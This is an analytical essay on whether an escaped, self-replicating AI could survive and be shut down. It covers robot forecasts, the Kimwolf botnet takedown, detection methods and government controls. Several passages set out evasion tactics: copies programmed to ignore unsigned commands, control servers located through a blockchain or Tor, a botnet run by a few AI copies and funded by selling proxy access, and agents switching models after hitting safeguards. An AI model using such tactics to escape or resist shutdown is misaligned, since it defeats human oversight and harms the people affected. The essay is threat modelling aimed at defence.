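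The research firm Counterpoint counted 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of this year and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. If shipments then doubled every year, factories would have built about 100 million humanoids by the end of 2036. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, forecasts 60,000 this year and 500,000 in 2030, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. That is growth of about 70% a year, slower than doubling, and at that rate the total would pass 100 million in 2039.

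These totals include robots that have already broken. On the doubling path, about 77 million robots would be working at the end of 2036 if each lasted two years, but about one million if each lasted a week, like Lee's robot with the bad elbow. Durability could matter more than several years of extra growth, and shipment figures don't measure it.

Shipment figures don't measure useful work either. Counterpoint's breakdown, reported in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), puts a third of the robots in entertainment, 27% in research and training-data production, 12.8% in manufacturing and 4.9% in logistics. Entertainment robots add to shipments without reducing the number of people an AI population would need. The manufacturing share doesn't show how many robots work in mines or chip plants.

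### Skipping the robots

An AI might not need millions of robots if laboratory research produced the tiny self-copying machines that Cotra described to Lee. She thinks such machines could make AIs self-sufficient before robots could. In her essay, she imagines AIs eventually running inside bacteria-like machines that would copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

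Growth like that would make the robot forecasts irrelevant. With enough to feed on, a gram of material that doubled once a day would become about a tonne in 20 days. The number of people the AI needs could also fall from tens of millions to almost none without staying in the thousands for long. Until then, the AI might need only a few laboratories, whose staff could think they were doing ordinary research.

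*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence could use existing DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology. Its reasoning is that humans started naked on the savannah and built an industrial civilisation, so a smarter being that started with our industry should find it easier. Humans took a very long time, though, and learned mostly by trial and error. A smarter AI could choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and materials to react.

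Lee thinks such a technology could take decades to develop and compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes beat birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near making a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Nobody knows how to manufacture something that heals as a cut finger does. The comparison is a reason to doubt quick success, although an AI wouldn't have to copy a bird or a hand if a simpler self-copying machine would do. No experiment has shown whether such a machine could support an AI. Cotra and Lee disagree about how fast a mind far beyond the best scientists could invent things, and robot tests can't settle that.

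### Counting the jobs

The robot route is easier to measure. Cotra wants a detailed map of everything that goes into producing and powering AI, showing which tasks people do and which machines do, starting with questions such as how automated TSMC's chip factories are. Globaia has done part of the groundwork by publishing an atlas of the physical supply chain, which covers 109 stages, 213 dependencies between them and 394 sites. It marks 32 chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. To turn such a map into a headcount, researchers would need to know how many people each stage needs, how long it could run without them, and how quickly newcomers could learn their jobs. The chokepoints would be a sensible place to start, because a few hundred irreplaceable people at one of them could matter more than a million elsewhere.

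Other measurements would help with particular disputes. Researchers could give untrained volunteers cameras and earpieces and measure how much data-centre maintenance they can do under an AI's direction. They could also have people remotely operate the same robots that models control. If a person can load a washing machine through the robot and the model can't, the limit is the model's control rather than the robot's hand. Companies could publish how long their robots run between repairs and what the repairs cost.

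If automation spread through the supply of chips and power using specialised machines and few humanoids, Cotra would count it as progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee would take the shortage of humanoids as a sign that people still had an essential role. Both could be right, because the number of people needed could fall from 20 million to 20,000 and then stay there for decades. An AI would then still depend on people, but it would need only one in 400,000 of them.

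## Can people still switch an escaped AI off?

An escaped AI that needs no willing helper may still survive only because nobody stops it. The company that rents it a server could close the account, and the owner of a hijacked computer could wipe the disk. The people who would have to cooperate to shut the AI down matter more at this stage than those who would help it, and there can be a great many of them.

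Suppose an AI has copies at 20 hosting companies, and each company has a 95% chance of finding and deleting the copies on its machines. The chance that all 20 succeed is about 36%. With 200 companies, it is about one in 29,000. The AI's copies keep running at a company that overlooks a warning email, just as they do at one that refuses to act.

People wouldn't have to delete every copy at once, though. In the earlier made-up example, where each copy started a new one every ten days, the population halved every week if copies lasted five days on average. At that rate, a thousand copies would fall to about one in ten weeks. Companies that respond slowly or not at all make this harder by raising the average time a copy lasts.

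### Who would have to act

If an AI relies on a commercial model, the model's provider can cut it off without anyone else's help. But the AI might then switch models. *The agents that could take over the internet — or not* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has seen attackers move to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards. The activity can also be hard to notice. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left roughly 18,000 posts on the old German wiki, and that researchers later found at least ten other sites the agents had used to communicate.

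An AI on rented servers depends on cloud companies. Each company can quickly delete the copies it hosts, but not copies elsewhere. A company can sometimes spot a bad customer from traffic alone. In December 2025, an employee of Lumen, an American network and hosting company, noticed that servers belonging to the Kimwolf botnet were communicating with a machine on Lumen's network. The machine turned out to be a control server, according to the investigator who received the tip (Peterson (2026), in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*). Kimwolf lasted longer elsewhere. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that researchers linked at least seven addresses at one smaller hosting company to the botnet between October and December.

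Internet providers can discard all traffic to and from an address. The computer at that address keeps running, but an AI on it can no longer earn money, spread or contact its other copies. Blocking one server this way is easy, but blocking ordinary homes is much harder. Someone using an account that Peterson attributes to the alleged operator of the Kimwolf botnet joked that nobody could "ban USA", because the botnet had more than 700,000 addresses there.

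The owners of those homes would normally have to clean up their own devices. Techzine's *Kimwolf botnet affects 2 million Android devices* advises them to wipe or destroy infected TV boxes, though few are likely to check. Sometimes a government can act for them. According to Lumen's *KV-botnet*, after a court issued a warrant in December 2023, the FBI apparently removed the malware from devices in another botnet by sending them commands. The hackers tried to rebuild, and Lumen blocked their new servers. An AI could make this harder by programming its copies to ignore commands it hadn't signed.

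Chipmakers and governments could limit an AI's growth, but depriving it of hardware would take years because the chips it already had would keep working. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, so governments could fairly easily track where new ones go. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially if they were smuggled. If a few countries refused to cooperate, others could pressure them, but the effort would fail if those countries had enough untracked chips.

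Cutting the power stops any computer. For a single data centre, this takes only the people who run the building or its backup generators, provided they know the AI is running there. If the AI were spread across home devices, grid operators would have to black out whole cities. Barnett cites a RAND report on even more drastic measures, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics on the ground with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. He warns that these might also fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

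### How much of Kimwolf survived

The campaign against the Kimwolf botnet shows what happens when many of these people do cooperate. Kimwolf's operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from thousands of machines until it stops working, and sold access to the infected devices' internet connections. The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices via Exposed ADB* (2026) reports that most of the worst-affected devices were unofficial TV boxes. The operators reached them through residential proxy services, companies that route their customers' traffic through ordinary homes.

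Lumen began blocking the Kimwolf botnet's control servers in October 2025. Over four months it blocked more than 550 servers belonging to Kimwolf and a related botnet, Aisuru, but the operators restored service within hours of the first blocks, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. On 27 December a Chinese proxy company, IPIDEA, closed the route Kimwolf had been using through its network. The security firm Synthient published the underlying flaw a week later. KrebsOnSecurity reports that this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets copied its method.

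The operators responded to two takedowns in December by releasing a version that found its control servers through a public blockchain, where no single company could delete the listing. If that failed, it used Tor, a network that hides where servers are. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this version in February.

In the largest operation, on 19 March 2026, American investigators seized domains and virtual servers belonging to Kimwolf and three other botnets, while Canadian and German police targeted the suspected operators. Together the four botnets had hijacked more than three million devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) lists 20 companies and other organisations that helped, as well as Dutch police and a Europol team.

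By May, Kimwolf was running again. Security experts told Peterson that it was using Tor and launching attacks of several terabits per second, compared with more than 30 at its peak. By that measure, it had between 3% and 30% of its former power. It is less clear how many devices survived. A draft email attributed to the alleged operator claimed 36.6 million, but that was a boast. Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man that month, according to CyberScoop's *Alleged leader of Kimwolf, a sweeping botnet for cybercriminals, arrested in Canada*. He had earlier denied involvement.

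Counts of DDoS attacks from all sources don't show clearly how well the takedown worked. Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites against such attacks, blocked 130 attacks larger than one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second, just after the takedown. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter. Cloudflare suggests that the takedown may explain the fall, but it is hard to see why the effect would have taken months to appear.

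The March operation seized the control servers, but millions of insecure devices remained in people's homes. In November, Google and its partners dismantled a different botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes that came with malware preinstalled (KrebsOnSecurity).

An escaped AI might be harder to stop than Kimwolf because there would be nobody to arrest. Investigators connected the suspect to Kimwolf partly because he had used the same internet addresses for his own email and for accounts that discussed the botnet. Someone who claimed to be his co-conspirator also talked to investigators. An AI without accomplices would avoid both problems. But people rebuilt Kimwolf after each setback, so its recovery is weak evidence that an AI could rebuild itself.

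### Finding an AI that stays quiet

Kimwolf was easy to notice because it kept attacking people. An AI that only tried to keep running would attract much less attention. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) proposes using public data to look for such systems. It draws on 14 expert interviews and lists 12 kinds of evidence that an AI might leave behind.

They gave priority to three methods. Investigators could collect conversations users have posted online and look for deception or scheming. They could search public records of domain names and security certificates for unexpected connections or copies. They could also compare what an AI tells its operators with what it does. An AI might give itself away by doing far more than a task requires, or by using very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose.

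Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable place to look for an escaped AI is traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, because an agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of them whenever it needs to reason. An AI running an open-weight model on its own machines wouldn't make those calls. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see less as systems move onto local hardware. They rate the chance of spotting replication as low from public data, but high if regulators could see companies' private records.

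They had no confirmed case on which to test these methods, and they don't think public data alone can reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They are more immediately concerned about a legitimately installed AI that gradually exceeds its limits while the organisation's staff stop checking its work. Public monitoring seems most likely to catch careless escaped AIs, such as agents that leave thousands of messages on a public wiki. It could still give a cloud company a reason to examine its private records.

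### Amodei's forecast and the compute leash

In September 2026, Amodei warned that in six to twelve months, between March and September 2027, an AI swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet. He did not say that one would. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down*, he thought that slowing development enough to gain even a year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

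Many security experts were sceptical. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, like Misra, thought the internet was too varied for a single takeover, and told Sabin that an attempt would be very expensive. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that people can invent any disaster if they don't have to explain the steps. Sabin also notes that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had some of their safeguards switched off.

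Others thought Amodei had a point about the damage. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of harm, because they would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti said that thousands of agents making merely adequate decisions at machine speed could be very disruptive.

The most specific objection came from Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals (he is not the Lee who debated Cotra). He argued that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices, but a swarm of AI agents needs either a commercial model, which the provider can cut off, or an open model and the money to run it. He called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

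Stolen processors would weaken people's control over an escaped AI, and the AI would not need to run a model on every machine. Kimwolf's devices ran ordinary malware controlled by a small number of servers, and an AI could run a botnet in the same way. At the rental price used earlier, ten servers for the AI would cost $146,000 a month. Kimwolf's operators charged $1,400 a month for unlimited use of their devices' connections, so an AI with a similar botnet could cover its server rent with about 105 customers at that price.

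Rob T. Lee's objection is therefore stronger against a botnet with a capable AI on every device than against one directed by a few copies of the AI. Defenders could still look for those few copies, and the botnet would be vulnerable if they were easy to find. But removing them might leave the malware in place for another copy to use later.

Dhamani is probably right that no swarm will control the entire internet by next September. A large botnet that survives repeated takedowns is much more plausible, since people have already built one. Since these experts spoke, both Astra models have beaten AISI's hardest test network, which strengthens the case that agents have the necessary hacking skills. But the test had no active defenders, so it provides little evidence about how long such a botnet would last.

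### What governments could still do

Governments can seize servers, restrict chip sales and order companies to act. Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that they could lose much of their power to restrain AI once a sufficiently dangerous model exists. His main reason is that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, while running it takes only a few. Governments can monitor the few sites big enough for training much more easily than every site where someone might run the finished model.

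Deleting the model would not fully solve the problem. Training leaves many copies and partial versions on different machines, and even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove this to a rival. If the developer had shared the weights with a small group, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they could not be sure they had succeeded. Once thousands of people had downloaded the weights, stopping everyone from running the model could become effectively impossible.

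A model that could replicate on its own would make this even harder, because governments can threaten or arrest people who use a banned model, but not the model itself.

This argument assumes that the model is dangerous enough for governments to want to stop it. Barnett includes models that could help build a more dangerous one. The argument also assumes that the model fits on hardware nobody monitors, which he considers very likely, and its last step assumes that the model can keep itself running. Barnett accepts that some self-replicating AIs might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm.

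Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. That is persuasive if governments need to eliminate every copy, as they might for a model that could design a pandemic. If the AI mainly committed fraud, governments could tolerate a few surviving copies as long as those copies lacked the compute to do much damage. He recommends preparing before a dangerous model exists, by building location tracking into new AI chips and encouraging small customers to rent processors remotely instead of buying them. Both measures would also make it easier to find the hardware an escaped AI was using.

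### When someone protects the AI

The people discussed so far failed to stop the AI because they were slow, careless or unaware of it. But a company might find an escaped AI and deliberately keep it running because it made money, or a government might do so because the AI was good at hacking the government's rivals.

A small refuge could sustain a population of copies that would otherwise die out. In the earlier example, copies that lasted five days on average would eventually disappear. Suppose that ten more copies run in a place where nobody removes them, and that each sends a new copy elsewhere every ten days. Those ten would keep about ten others running outside the refuge indefinitely. If the copies outside lasted nine days instead of five, there would be about ninety of them.

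A company might not be able to shelter an escaped AI for long. In July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut, a proxy service run by a publicly traded Israeli company. About two weeks earlier, KrebsOnSecurity had linked NetNut to a botnet of at least two million devices. Whatever the company knew about the botnet, its legal status did not prevent the seizure. A company sheltering an AI would face the same risk unless its own government protected it.

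A government would be much harder to overrule. It might also protect an AI without meaning to, by refusing to let foreign inspectors into a military data centre where the AI was secretly running. Barnett expects disputes over such sites, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He also thinks governments worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be willing to enforce the rules against others, with military force in extreme cases.

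People who deliberately protect an escaped AI would probably matter more than people who willingly help it escape. An AI may not need help to escape, but a protector can keep it running after everyone else has found it and tried to remove it. Until then, the AI may be better off without a protector, since it can survive by going unnoticed and a protector might give it away.

A protector could also turn against the AI. A government that kept an AI in its own data centre could switch it off, or trade it away in negotiations with a rival. The government would be less likely to do either if it came to depend on the AI.
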